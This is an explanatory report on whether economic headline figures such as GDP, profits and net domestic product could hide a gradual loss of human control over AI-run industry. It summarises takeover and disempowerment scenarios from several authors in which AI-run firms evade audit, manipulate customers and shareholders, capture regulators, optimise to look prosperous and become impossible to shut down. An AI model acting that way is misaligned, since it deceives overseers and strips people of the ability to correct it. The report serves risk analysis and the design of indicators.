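# How rising economic indicators could hide a loss of human control over AI-run industry, and how to check

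## The claim, and three things that could drift

Governments, investors and journalists judge an economy by a few published figures, often called headline indicators, such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP), company profits and share prices. Ministers and chief executives have to explain a fall in these figures but are rarely asked to explain a rise. Several researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that relying on the figures in this way could fail badly in an economy where AI systems make most of the decisions. They describe economies in which output grows, profits are high and goods become cheaper while people lose the power to change what the economy does, and few raise an alarm because the figures look excellent.

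These accounts are thought experiments about economies unlike any that exist. Their claim about statistics is easier to examine, because economists know a good deal about how each figure is produced and how similar figures have failed before.

Four terms recur throughout. GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. "Final" means that a loaf counts when a household buys it, but the flour in it does not count again. A firm's profit is its sales minus its costs. The labour share is the part of national income, or of business-sector income, that goes to people for their work. A company report is a firm's published account of its sales, costs, profit, property and debts, and outside auditors check the yearly accounts against the firm's records.

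A company's profit can rise and its contribution to GDP can hold steady while the labour share falls. Suppose a bakery sells bread for 100, buys flour and electricity for 40 and pays its bakers 45, leaving a profit of 15. It adds 60 to GDP, and the labour share of that 60 is 75%. The owner then installs machines that do nearly all the work. Sales and purchases stay the same, the wage bill falls to 5 and profit rises to 55, ignoring the cost of the machines. The bakery still adds 60 to GDP, but the labour share has dropped to about 8%.

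### The production web

The fullest version of the claim is a piece of fiction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, firm or machine is the cause.

In the main story, software companies sell "management assistants" that analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, so they let it, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, which pushes them to do the same. A growing number of firms become AI-run, meaning that AI systems make most operating and management decisions, whoever owns the firm.

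These firms negotiate and close deals faster than others, and they begin to trade with one another. A small economy forms among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls this network a production web, and it can run with no input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of the web's companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

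Customers benefit from this because the web sells them many goods and services at very low prices. Oversight does not keep up. Human-managed banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that payments in ordinary money left. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Examining the firms' real objectives does not help, because they consist of large, opaque networks of parameters that developers once tuned for productive business practice. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". A lawsuit would also fail, because competition law in the story follows the consumer welfare standard, which is based on whether a company's conduct harms consumers, so cheap goods count in the company's favour.

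By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms no longer have any reason to please people. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer live.

Critch wrote the story in four versions to show that the order of events and who the actors are matter little as long as competition keeps rewarding faster production. Management software comes first in version 1a, the one told above, and coding software comes first in version 1b. Version 1d begins with a new digital currency and autonomous trading programs, and unfolds much faster.

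Version 1c is the most useful for anyone who works with statistics. In this version the banks automate themselves and keep up, so money can still be traced. Regulators ask for more information than before, in regular, detailed reports on what the firms and their banks spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their GDP, export revenue, and supply of goods and services to citizens boom. Countries with stricter rules either loosen them too or become less significant.

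The explicit GDP boom therefore occurs in a version where officials have plenty of data. The records an auditor needs no longer exist in version 1a, while an auditor in version 1c has them but needs a way to tell from them whether people are still in charge. These problems call for different remedies. People in version 1c are also defeated even though some of them see the danger and ask their governments to shut the web down, because the governments find no way to do so short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

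Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, and described its good years more fully. Global productivity rises enormously, and average quality of life improves in almost every country. Many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. The turning point that follows is so gradual that the characters find it difficult to perceive. Critch and Russell explain it by arguing that once the companies in the web supply one another, they don't need people as workers or customers, so production and consumption give them no incentive to protect human well-being.

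Economists have said for decades that GDP is a poor measure of welfare, but a better measure of living standards would not reveal the loss of human control in this story, at least early on. During the good years, household consumption, leisure, health and reported life satisfaction would probably all improve. Reported satisfaction would be even higher in version 1d, where the trading programs build free solar-powered homes, give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation, and run news sites that spread a favourable view of the new economy.

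It is unclear how likely any of this is. A reader who called Critch's post one of the most important on its subject was still not convinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. If enough companies or customers did so, the loop among AI-run firms would close slowly or only in some industries.

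### Getting what one can measure

Critch's characters really are prosperous and their goods really are cheap, so his story does not need false statistics. *What failure looks like*, an earlier essay by Paul Christiano (2019), gives a reason to expect that the figures themselves would go wrong. It contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help someone live well. Christiano also contrasts increasing "my wealth on paper" with increasing effective control over resources, which is close to the subject of this report.

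Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people search a vast number of strategies for the ones that score well. This works only when results can be scored, so people use measurable proxies for what matters, and for a while the proxies serve them well. Profit, for example, at first measures the value that companies deliver to customers. Later in his scenario, much of the profit comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Owning shares may then bring little influence, so we may not be able to rely on human shareholders to control AI-run firms.

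At first, people notice such failures, improve the proxies and add restrictions. As the system grows more complex, these repairs also become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand them to automated trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. Christiano expects no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. He also lists "appear to be prosperous" among the measurable goals that the system pursues. An honest statistical office could report Critch's boom correctly and still miss the loss of human control. In Christiano's scenario, the office would also have to check whether the systems it measures had influenced its figures.

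Neither author claims that the deceptive phase would last long. Christiano, answering comments on the essay, wrote that the period could look pretty brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between the loss of control and an open takeover by machines. He added that his median expectation was that people would solve the underlying technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, doubted that such in-between states would be stable. He thought people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. The length of this phase matters a great deal for measurement. Most large economies publish GDP every quarter, so a one-year phase would give an analyst about four new figures, all open to later revision. A twenty-year phase would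 leave time to build new statistics and learn how they behave.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) directly states that economic growth could hide a loss of human control. The argument covers culture and the state as well as the economy, and it does not require any AI system to plot or rebel.

The argument is that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Two US figures indicate how strongly the economy currently depends on people as workers and consumers. About 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending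 is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, both kinds of dependence weaken, because wages dwindle, and so does the spending they pay for unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

The state may not step in. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less than one that taxes their wages, and so has less reason to represent them. If it also provides most people's income, it gains power over them. Companies, meanwhile, can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

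Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but lose their share of economic influence. The labour share tends towards zero, and people live on returns from capital, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems control a growing part of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. In the extreme case, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building enormous computing facilities for purposes that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect substantial growth and apparent prosperity in this outcome, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power".

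In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy is rich. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable while total output rises. Markets could also stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on because other business is more profitable. Some things, such as virtual entertainment, might still be plentiful.

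The argument that growth would mask the change is much stronger for the relative case than for the absolute one. If food, housing and energy moved out of reach, consumer price indices and household surveys would show it, since statistical offices already collect those prices and ask about those hardships. But by then people may have lost the means to do anything about it. For the relative case, the paper offers reasoning but no worked national accounts, and its wording ("might", "potentially") is suitably cautious. Its scenario also includes a warning sign, since the labour share, a published statistic, is expected to fall towards zero. Wages are a less reliable signal. In a simplified model charted in the paper, they grow during the first stage of automation and collapse before it is complete.

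This whole line of thought assumes uninterrupted progress in AI, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds in all the accounts it examines. If progress stalled while people were still needed for a fair part of the work, the labour share might fall but settle well above zero, and people would keep some of their leverage.

A scenario that unsettled Wall Street in February 2026 sounds similar, but in that one the public would easily see that something was wrong. In an essay set in June 2028, the analysis firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah imagined white-collar workers losing their jobs while the owners of computing power grew rich. They called the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Citadel Securities demolishes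 viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the scenario the American S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the story works only if labour income collapses completely and the owners of capital spend none of their gains, whereas in practice they reinvest profits, distribute them, pay tax on them or spend them. This is a fair objection to Ghost GDP, but it barely affects the production web, in which firms do spend their profits, increasingly on one another. Another point, which Lichtenberg took from Citadel's reply, applies to both scenarios. Mass automation would raise the demand for computing power and therefore its price, and firms would keep human workers wherever computing cost more than their labour.

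### Benefit, direction and control

All these accounts describe drift, a lasting fall in how well an economy serves people or how accountable it is to them, but they differ in which of these falls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, gives the clearest reason for keeping the possibilities apart: people might stay numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It also notes that formal authority could survive after effective influence had disappeared. Anyone measuring drift therefore has to separate three things.

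Benefit is about who receives the output. People can lose it while they still pay for production and can still stop it. Suppose residents' taxes keep a town bus route running, and the residents can have the council cancel it at any meeting. If the bus runs only at hours when nobody travels, they get nothing from it.

Direction concerns whose spending determines what is made. A village library might depend on a wealthy donor. The villagers own the building, set the rules and could refuse the gift, and they borrow and enjoy the books. But the donor's spending determines which books arrive, so if the donor prefers military history, the shelves will fill with it.

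Control concerns who can change or stop production. An office may use accounting software that works well, and its subscription fees, together with those of other customers, determine what the supplier develops next. After ten years, all the office's records are in a format that no other program can read. The office still benefits from the software and its spending still influences the supplier, but it could not leave or demand a different product without shutting down its own work for months. Critch and Russell give the much larger example of the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

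In the production web, control is lost first, when managers let software run their staff. Direction follows as the firms come to trade mainly with one another. Benefit is lost last, after rising for years. Profits and GDP measure how much firms earn and how much a country produces, so at best they indicate something about benefit, and very little about who could stop the firms. In Ghost GDP the order is reversed, and benefit to workers collapses early, so ordinary figures would show it.

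The average benefit to people can rise while most of them gain nothing. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, GDP per head grew while wages stagnated, a period that, as Lichtenberg recounts, the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Humans controlled that economy throughout, so a fall in some people's share of output is not in itself evidence that AI systems have taken anything over. The same is true of direction and control, which can pass from many people to a few without passing to AI systems.

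### Four claims in one

The statement that good figures would hide a loss of human control contains four separate claims. Evidence can support one and count against another, and not every author above holds all four.

1. *Headline indicators would rise.* Version 1c of Critch's story has this happening in the countries with the loosest rules, and Kulveit and colleagues think it likely under relative disempowerment. Neither source works through the accounts. The answer for GDP depends partly on which purchases by AI-run firms count as final, and the answer for profits depends on how freely those firms compete.

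2. *Other published figures would not warn.* This is a much bolder claim, because statistical offices publish hundreds of series besides the famous ones. The labour share is an awkward case for it. To rescue the claim, one would have to show that the labour share would hold up, or that people would see it fall and take the fall for something harmless.

3. *New measures could not do better.* Christiano's essay comes nearest to saying this, since he expects each improved proxy to fail in its turn once powerful systems optimise for it. He also expects the improvements to work for a while. Kulveit and colleagues evidently disagree with the claim, as they propose measures of their own, among them the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

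4. *A warning would come too late or go unheeded.* This claim can be true even if the other three are false. The citizens in version 1c who ask for a shutdown have understood their situation, and better statistics would not have made the shutdown possible. Christiano thinks that states which did put on the brakes would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch and Russell's version even a successful shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. A government that received a clear warning at that stage would have to weigh it against a certain and immediate loss, with most voters still living better than their parents did. The value of any indicator thus depends on how early it moves, and on whether people could at that point still run the economy without the firms they were worried about.

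## Working out what GDP would record

Whether GDP would rise as AI-run firms took over production depends largely on what those firms bought from one another. Statisticians usually build GDP up from four kinds of spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Consumption is what households buy for their own use, such as food, haircuts and electricity. Investment is spending on buildings, machines, software and other things that firms will use in production for more than a year, plus new homes and any rise in stocks of unsold goods. Government spending covers services such as schools and courts but leaves out pensions and benefits, which count towards GDP only when recipients spend the money. Net exports are exports minus imports.

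Buying from abroad does not in itself lower GDP. Statisticians subtract imports because the other lines already include them, and GDP covers only what the country produces. When a firm buys an imported server for 100, investment rises by 100, net exports fall by 100 and GDP does not change. In an example ColoradoBiz reports from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a US shop pays $500 for a sofa made in China and sells it for $1,000, and US GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

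### Why inputs cancel out and machines do not

Suppose an AI-run mine sells ore for 30 to an AI-run steelworks, which sells steel for 50 to an AI-run robot maker, which sells finished robots for 100. (The numbers here and in the illustrations below are invented.) The three sales come to 180, but GDP rises by only 100, the price of the robots. Adding up the value each firm contributes gives the same total: 30 from the mine, 20 from the steelworks and 50 from the robot maker. If the mine charged 40 for the same ore, its contribution would rise by 10, the steelworks' would fall by 10, and GDP would not change. A production web could therefore trade any volume of inputs internally and add only the value of its finished goods to GDP.

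Statisticians count a robot as a final good even if the buyer is another AI-run mine that will use it to dig ore for more robots. Ore is used up in making steel, but a robot lasts for years, so they count its whole price as investment. The usual justification is that the robot will one day help make something for people, but statisticians count the sale whether or not it does.

Similar spending on AI can count as either an input or an investment. A firm buys an input when it rents computing power by the hour, but it invests when it buys the servers. This distinction affects how GDP would record Kulveit and colleagues' extreme case, a huge computing facility that serves no human purpose. Building the facility would add its full cost to GDP. Running it might add nothing, because if it sold no services, its spending on electricity would be a loss that offset the power station's contribution.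 But if statisticians classified the computing as software the firm was making for its own use, they would count it as investment and value it at its production cost, so the electricity bill would raise GDP.

### Ten years of building machines

In the following example, a country's AI-run firms spend ten years mainly building machines for one another, while prices and population stay the same.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Growth per year |
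|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70 | 80 | 1.3% |
| Investment | 18 | 150 | 23.6% |
| Government spending | 17 | 20 | 1.6% |
| Net exports | -5 | 0 | |
| **GDP** | **100** | **250** | **9.6%** |
| Depreciation | 15 | 100 | 20.9% |
| **Net domestic product** | **85** | **150** | **5.8%** |

GDP grows by about 9.6% a year, a rate most governments would welcome, while consumption grows by about 1.3%. GDP rises by 150 in total, of which investment accounts for 132 and household consumption for 10. The share of the country's output that households buy falls from 70% to 32%.

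The headline figure doesn't show this, but the table beneath it does, and statistical offices publish such a table with every GDP release. The claim that published GDP figures would give no warning therefore holds only if people read just the headline, or read the rest and find an innocent explanation. Such an explanation would be easy to find, because China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for about two decades, and countries catching up with richer ones often hold back consumption for years in order to consume more later. A high investment share is thus a reason to ask when the machines will start producing for households, and what they have produced for households so far.

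If a country sold its machines abroad, its AI-run firms would add to exports, and someone who looked only for a surge in investment would miss the same pattern. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, already has a trade surplus of 24% of GDP, according to *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a column by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal published in the Hindustan Times. For a single country, the sum of investment and net exports would capture the machines whether they were sold at home or abroad. For the world, exports and imports cancel out and the machines all appear as investment.

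The split between consumption and investment gives some evidence of who benefits and whose spending directs production, but no arrangement of the table's lines would show whether humans are in control. If every line had grown to two and a half times its year 0 value, GDP would again be 250 and consumption would be 175. That table would look normal, yet it could describe the good years of Critch's production web.

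### Taking off what wears out

GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the value lost as machines and buildings wear out or become obsolete. Net domestic product (NDP) subtracts this loss, called depreciation, so it comes closer to what a country could consume in a year without running down its equipment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, publishes NDP, but it gets far less attention than GDP.

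In the illustration, depreciation rises from 15 to 100. NDP grows by 5.8% a year, from 85 to 150, so it shows a considerably smaller boom than GDP does. It also shows that two thirds of the machines built in year 10 only replace worn-out ones. But 5.8% is still more than four times the growth rate of consumption, because NDP counts the other third, a net addition of 50 to the stock of machines, as if it were as valuable as consumer goods such as bread.

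NDP would match what people receive only if the capital stock stopped growing. If investment stayed at 150 and depreciation rose to the same level, NDP would be 100, equal to consumption plus government spending, and would have grown about 1.6% a year since year 0. NDP is therefore least informative during the expansion, when a warning would be most useful.

How much NDP reveals also depends on how long the machines last. For depreciation to reach 100 in this example, with investment growing at a steady rate, machines must lose nearly half their value every year, which is fast even for computer chips. If they lost only 10% a year, as long-lived plant might, depreciation in year 10 would be a little under 50. NDP would be just over 200 and would have grown by about 9% a year, almost as fast as GDP. An AI-run economy that built dams, railways and power stations for its own use would therefore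 look healthier in net terms than one that built chips, regardless of how much people got from either.

### What the American figures showed in 2026

Ip broke down US growth in this way for the first quarter of 2026. BEA's first estimate put growth at an annual rate of 2.0%, which means GDP rose by about 0.5% in the quarter itself. Ip found that investment grew at rates of 43% in tech equipment, 23% in software and 22% in data-centre buildings, while it fell in housing, in offices and factories, and in trucks and aircraft. His "back-of-the-envelope" estimate was that the AI economy grew 31% and everything else 0.1%.

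Those two numbers imply that the AI economy made up about 6% of GDP and supplied almost all the growth, but Ip went on to explain that imports undermine that reading. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that spending on computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of the quarter's 2% growth before subtracting imports, and only 0.4 points afterwards, because most of the money went to factories abroad. A split that credits AI with the full 1.7 points must subtract the imports from the rest of the economy, which then appears not to have grown.

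Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reached a figure in between. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. A component's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so equipment that made up 1% of GDP and grew by 43% would add 0.43 percentage points. Because the accounts do not separate the computers that firms import from those that households import, the economists multiplied the import and export figures by the share of capital goods in the total of capital and consumer goods.

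Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports, and 0.14 after subtracting net imports of computers and parts. In the first quarter of 2026, it added about 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after them. The net contribution thus rose about fivefold, mostly because the spending itself contributed more, and partly because imports subtracted 0.45 points instead of 0.61.

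Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* used an earlier version of these estimates, from when BEA had lowered its figure for first-quarter growth to 1.6%. AI accounted for 0.63 points of that and the rest of the economy for 0.97. The 0.97 points is far from 0.1%, although the two are not quite comparable because the first is a contribution to growth and the second is a growth rate. The accounting also leaves out any effect of AI on efficiency in other industries or on spending by shareholders whose wealth has risen.

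Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is rough. The accounts have no line for AI, so the estimate includes power lines that serve ordinary factories and leaves out networking equipment that serves data centres. Official data may also miss some of the boom. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that US GDP would be about 0.4% higher if the accounts fully included the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

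Revisions add to the difficulty. According to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that collects its GDP announcements, first-quarter growth was revised from 2.0% to 1.6%, then to 2.1%, and in September to 2.5%. This 0.9-point range is larger than the Federal Reserve economists' whole estimate for AI. Ip's column gave consumption growth as 1.6%, but by the end of July *U.S. GDP growth slows to 1.5% annual rate in second quarter* (2026), from the National Association of Manufacturers, put it at 0.5%. An analyst comparing investment with consumption for that quarter would have found a modest gap in April and a much wider one in July.

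The gap did not last. Consumption grew at a rate of 3.2% in the second quarter, and The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports 4.2% for the third, when GDP grew by 4.3%. Business spending on equipment rose by 21.8% in that quarter, so investment was still growing much faster than consumption, but consumption was not nearly flat as it is in the illustration. Higher-income households, made richer by rising share prices, contributed most to the strong spending, and households in general were saving less. A fall in AI shares could therefore weaken consumption as well as investment.

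### Ghost GDP and the need for buyers

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the story that made "Ghost GDP" famous, centers on the question of who would buy the rest of the output if people bought so little of it. It describes a loop in which AI improves, companies lay off white-collar staff, the staff spend less, and companies with weaker sales protect their margins by buying more AI. At first in this scenario, GDP before adjustment for inflation grows at mid-to-high single-digit rates, and productivity rises faster than at any time since the 1950s. The people who lose their jobs are mostly high earners, who use their savings to keep up appearances for two or three quarters.

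But by the second quarter of 2027 in the story, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. GDP therefore shows the trouble within about a year of the euphoria, and bond investors notice it even earlier. This makes Ghost GDP a weaker account of how growth could hide a disaster for a long time than its name suggests.

The name also fits awkwardly with national accounting. In the national accounts, every unit of output is either sold or added to stocks, which counts as investment, and someone receives a matching income. In Citrini's own example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million. Half of that goes to the suppliers of AI, and if sales hold up, the other half becomes extra profit. GDP has not yet changed, because the company's output is the same and the AI it buys is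 an input. The later effect on GDP depends on how the suppliers and shareholders use their $30 million. If they spend it at home on new data centres, GDP holds steady and only its composition changes. If they leave it idle or spend it on imported chips, GDP falls because the workers are spending less.

Citadel Securities' reply rested on the same point. Whether investment could fill the gap depends partly on how much it grows. Ip reports that Morgan Stanley expects the five largest AI data-centre companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, an increase of up to $300 billion. Household consumption is about 70% of a US GDP of $31 trillion, or nearly $22 trillion, so the extra investment could make up for a fall in consumption of about 1.4% if it all went to American producers. But in the two quarters for which Axios gives the Federal Reserve economists' figures,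 only about 20% and 60%, respectively, of the contribution from AI spending remained after subtracting imports. At those rates, the extra investment would offset a fall of between 0.3% and 0.9%. The losses in Citrini's story are far larger, with unemployment above 10%. So over a year or two, the objection that output needs buyers holds for the United States, and GDP would fall if households cut back sharply.

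In the ten-year illustration, investment grows from 18 to 150. This is arithmetically possible, because AI-run firms could save the 150 that households and government do not spend by keeping their profits and using them to buy one another's machines. It is harder to explain why they would. A company with human shareholders builds a factory because it expects to sell what the factory makes and eventually pay its owners. If households buy only 1.3% more each year, such a company soon has all the factories it needs. Shareholders who wanted to enjoy their wealth would also demand dividends and spend some of them, which would raise consumption.

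Investment could keep growing without consumers if the firms pursued growth for its own sake, or if their owners could no longer make them pay out. Critch's production web is such a case. The need for buyers is therefore an objection to Citrini's crash-free months and a puzzle for ordinary capitalism, but it would not prevent growth in a web of firms that no longer answer to people. The GDP table could help detect such a web, because a long investment boom whose products never reach households, and which does not collapse for lack of customers, would be hard to explain if the firms were still working for human owners.

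### Prices, free services and private money

The illustration kept prices fixed. In practice AI would probably make many things much cheaper, and the headline growth rate would then depend on how statisticians adjusted for the price changes.

Suppose a country spends 10 on computing and 90 on everything else. Over ten years the price of computing falls by 99% and the quantity rises a hundredfold, so spending on both stays the same. The same correct data then give three different figures for growth in output. Output grows almost elevenfold when valued at the old prices and 11% when valued at the new ones. The US accounts avoid choosing between the two by updating prices continually and linking the growth rates together, which gives growth of about 60% over the decade.

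The same effect can make an investment boom look smaller when it is measured in current money. If the price of machines in the ten-year illustration had fallen by 80%, the investment of 150 would cost 30 in current money. GDP in current money would be 130, and consumption would still be 62% of it. Anyone looking for the shift towards machines should therefore compare quantities as well as shares of spending.

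Adjusting for quality raises a similar problem. When a new chip costs the same as the old one but works twice as fast, statisticians try to record a halving of the price of computing. Measured output then doubles, although the number of chips and the money spent have not changed. This adjustment is reasonable for a buyer who values speed, but if AI-run firms kept buying faster chips for their own purposes, it would raise real investment and GDP year after year even if no household benefited.

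In services, GDP can instead understate output. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. For example, a translation agency that used to translate 100 documents at 10 each might now use AI to translate 300 at 2 each, reducing its revenue from 1,000 to 600. An analyst with a good price index would find that output had tripled, but one who adjusted revenue for a 3% rise in translators' wages would report that output had fallen by more than 40%.

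GDP leaves out free services almost completely. When a family replaces a paid tutor with a free AI tutor, recorded consumption falls even if the lessons are better. The Citrini story contains several changes like this. In one, AI agents push estate agents' commissions for buyers from 2.5–3% of a home's price to under 1%. Commissions are part of GDP, so the money value of output falls even though buyers move into the same homes and keep more of their savings. Very cheap or free goods could therefore hold GDP down in the good years of Critch's story, and the statistics might understate how much people's lives had improved.

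Payments outside official currencies could make measured GDP too high or too low. Citrini's AI agents avoid card fees by paying in stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against an official currency, and Critch's firms switch to their own digital currencies. The national accounts should in principle include such trades at market value, but the trades are hard to find. Suppose a firm sells a finished machine for 100 after paying 60 in tokens for parts. If the tax records miss both sides of the parts deal, GDP is still correct, because the machine's price already includes the parts. If they show only the supplier's sale, GDP comes out 60 too high, and if they show only the machine maker's purchase, it is 60 too low. A machine bought entirely with tokens might be missing from recorded investment. Comparing spending with income and with electricity use would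 catch some of these errors, though much less easily if firms deliberately supplied false records.

### Whether GDP would move in time

Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics but could widen inequality of wealth. Soto and colleagues give some possible reasons. Firms use AI as an input, so its contribution is spread among the industries that buy it and is not recorded separately. Statisticians do not fully capture spending on reorganisation and other intangible assets that make a new technology useful. Measured productivity gains from earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy also came years after the investment.

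Spence's prediction is hard to reconcile with the production web, because if an AI economy barely registers in GDP, the figures won't show a boom that could reassure people. Both could still be true at different times. GDP might show little sign of firms handing their decisions to AI, and start to climb only once the web was building on a large scale.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the delay could be fatal. He starts from what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be a single event but is more likely to be a drawn-out loss of influence. More capable AI would cause both faster world GDP growth and the point of no return, each after its own delay. Nobody has shown that the same abilities cause both, or that the delays are equal,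 so there is no good reason to expect the two to happen at the same time. He compares using GDP to predict AI with using past global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

He gives several reasons why growth might come later. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. A very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still advise a political faction. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, so abilities that could raise output never do. Even convincing officials that a faulty safety method works would be easier than transforming the world economy.

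Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World GDP was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. By then the peoples under European rule had long since lost the chance to prevent that rule. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, and world GDP before 1850 is reconstructed from thin records. He also calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth takes off.

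The argument is strongest where AI gains power through politics, war or persuasion. It is weaker where AI gains power by running firms, because those firms have to produce and invest to become indispensable, and GDP would include much of that activity as it happened. Even then, managers could hand over decisions to AI long before new factories appeared. Flat GDP would therefore not be evidence that people were still in charge, and anyone who used a rise in GDP to date the loss of control would date it too late.

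### How Ireland replaced a misleading figure

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, a figure it later revised down slightly. Few people believed that the country had become a quarter richer, and the economist Paul Krugman called the figure "leprechaun economics". Multinational companies had moved valuable patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, and under the international rules for calculating GDP, the income from these assets now counted as Irish production. Some of the goods never passed through Ireland, because factories abroad made them under contract for the subsidiaries.

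Gross national income (GNI), an existing alternative, excludes profits that belong to foreign owners. It was also too high for Ireland, partly because it includes depreciation. Suppose a foreign-owned subsidiary earns 100 from its patents, sets aside 40 for their loss of value and has a profit of 60. GNI excludes the 60 but counts the 40 as Irish income, although that money only maintains an asset for the foreign owner.

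In autumn 2016 the statistics office set up a review group under Philip Lane, the governor of the central bank, and it adopted the group's main proposal. In July 2017 it published modified gross national income (GNI*), which subtracts three things from GNI: depreciation on foreign-owned intellectual property, depreciation on aircraft that Irish companies lease to airlines, and the retained profits of companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland for legal or tax purposes while their shareholders lived elsewhere. For 2016, GNI* was about €189 billion, nearly a third less than GDP of about €276 billion.

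Ireland took a year from the announcement, and up to two and a half years from the events of 2015, to produce a new measure. It had a competent statistics office, only a handful of companies to examine and an obviously implausible growth figure. Growth of 9.6% a year would attract less suspicion, since real economies have grown that fast. If the period between losing control and noticing it lasted only about a year, as Christiano thought possible, a new measure produced at Ireland's speed would arrive after that period had ended.

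Copying GNI* would not be enough, because it only takes out income that belongs to people abroad. On paper, residents could own all of an AI-run firm, even if it reinvested everything it earned in machines for other AI-run firms. Its profits and the depreciation on its machines would all stay in GNI*. In the ten-year illustration, if residents owned all the firms and received no income from abroad, GNI* would equal GDP and also grow by 9.6% a year.

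## Working out what profits and company reports would record

Profits might not boom as AI-run firms took over. The bakery in the earlier illustration raised its profit from 15 to 55 by replacing its bakers with machines, but it could keep that gain only until its rivals bought the same machines. If competition then cut its revenue from the same amount of bread from 100 to 60, and it still spent 40 on flour and electricity and 5 on wages, its profit would return to 15 and the gain would go to its customers through lower prices. Goods in Critch's story are very cheap, which suggests this kind of competition, so many of his firms might report ordinary profits. High profits would last mainly where firms owned something scarce, such as land or chip factories, or agreed not to undercut one another.

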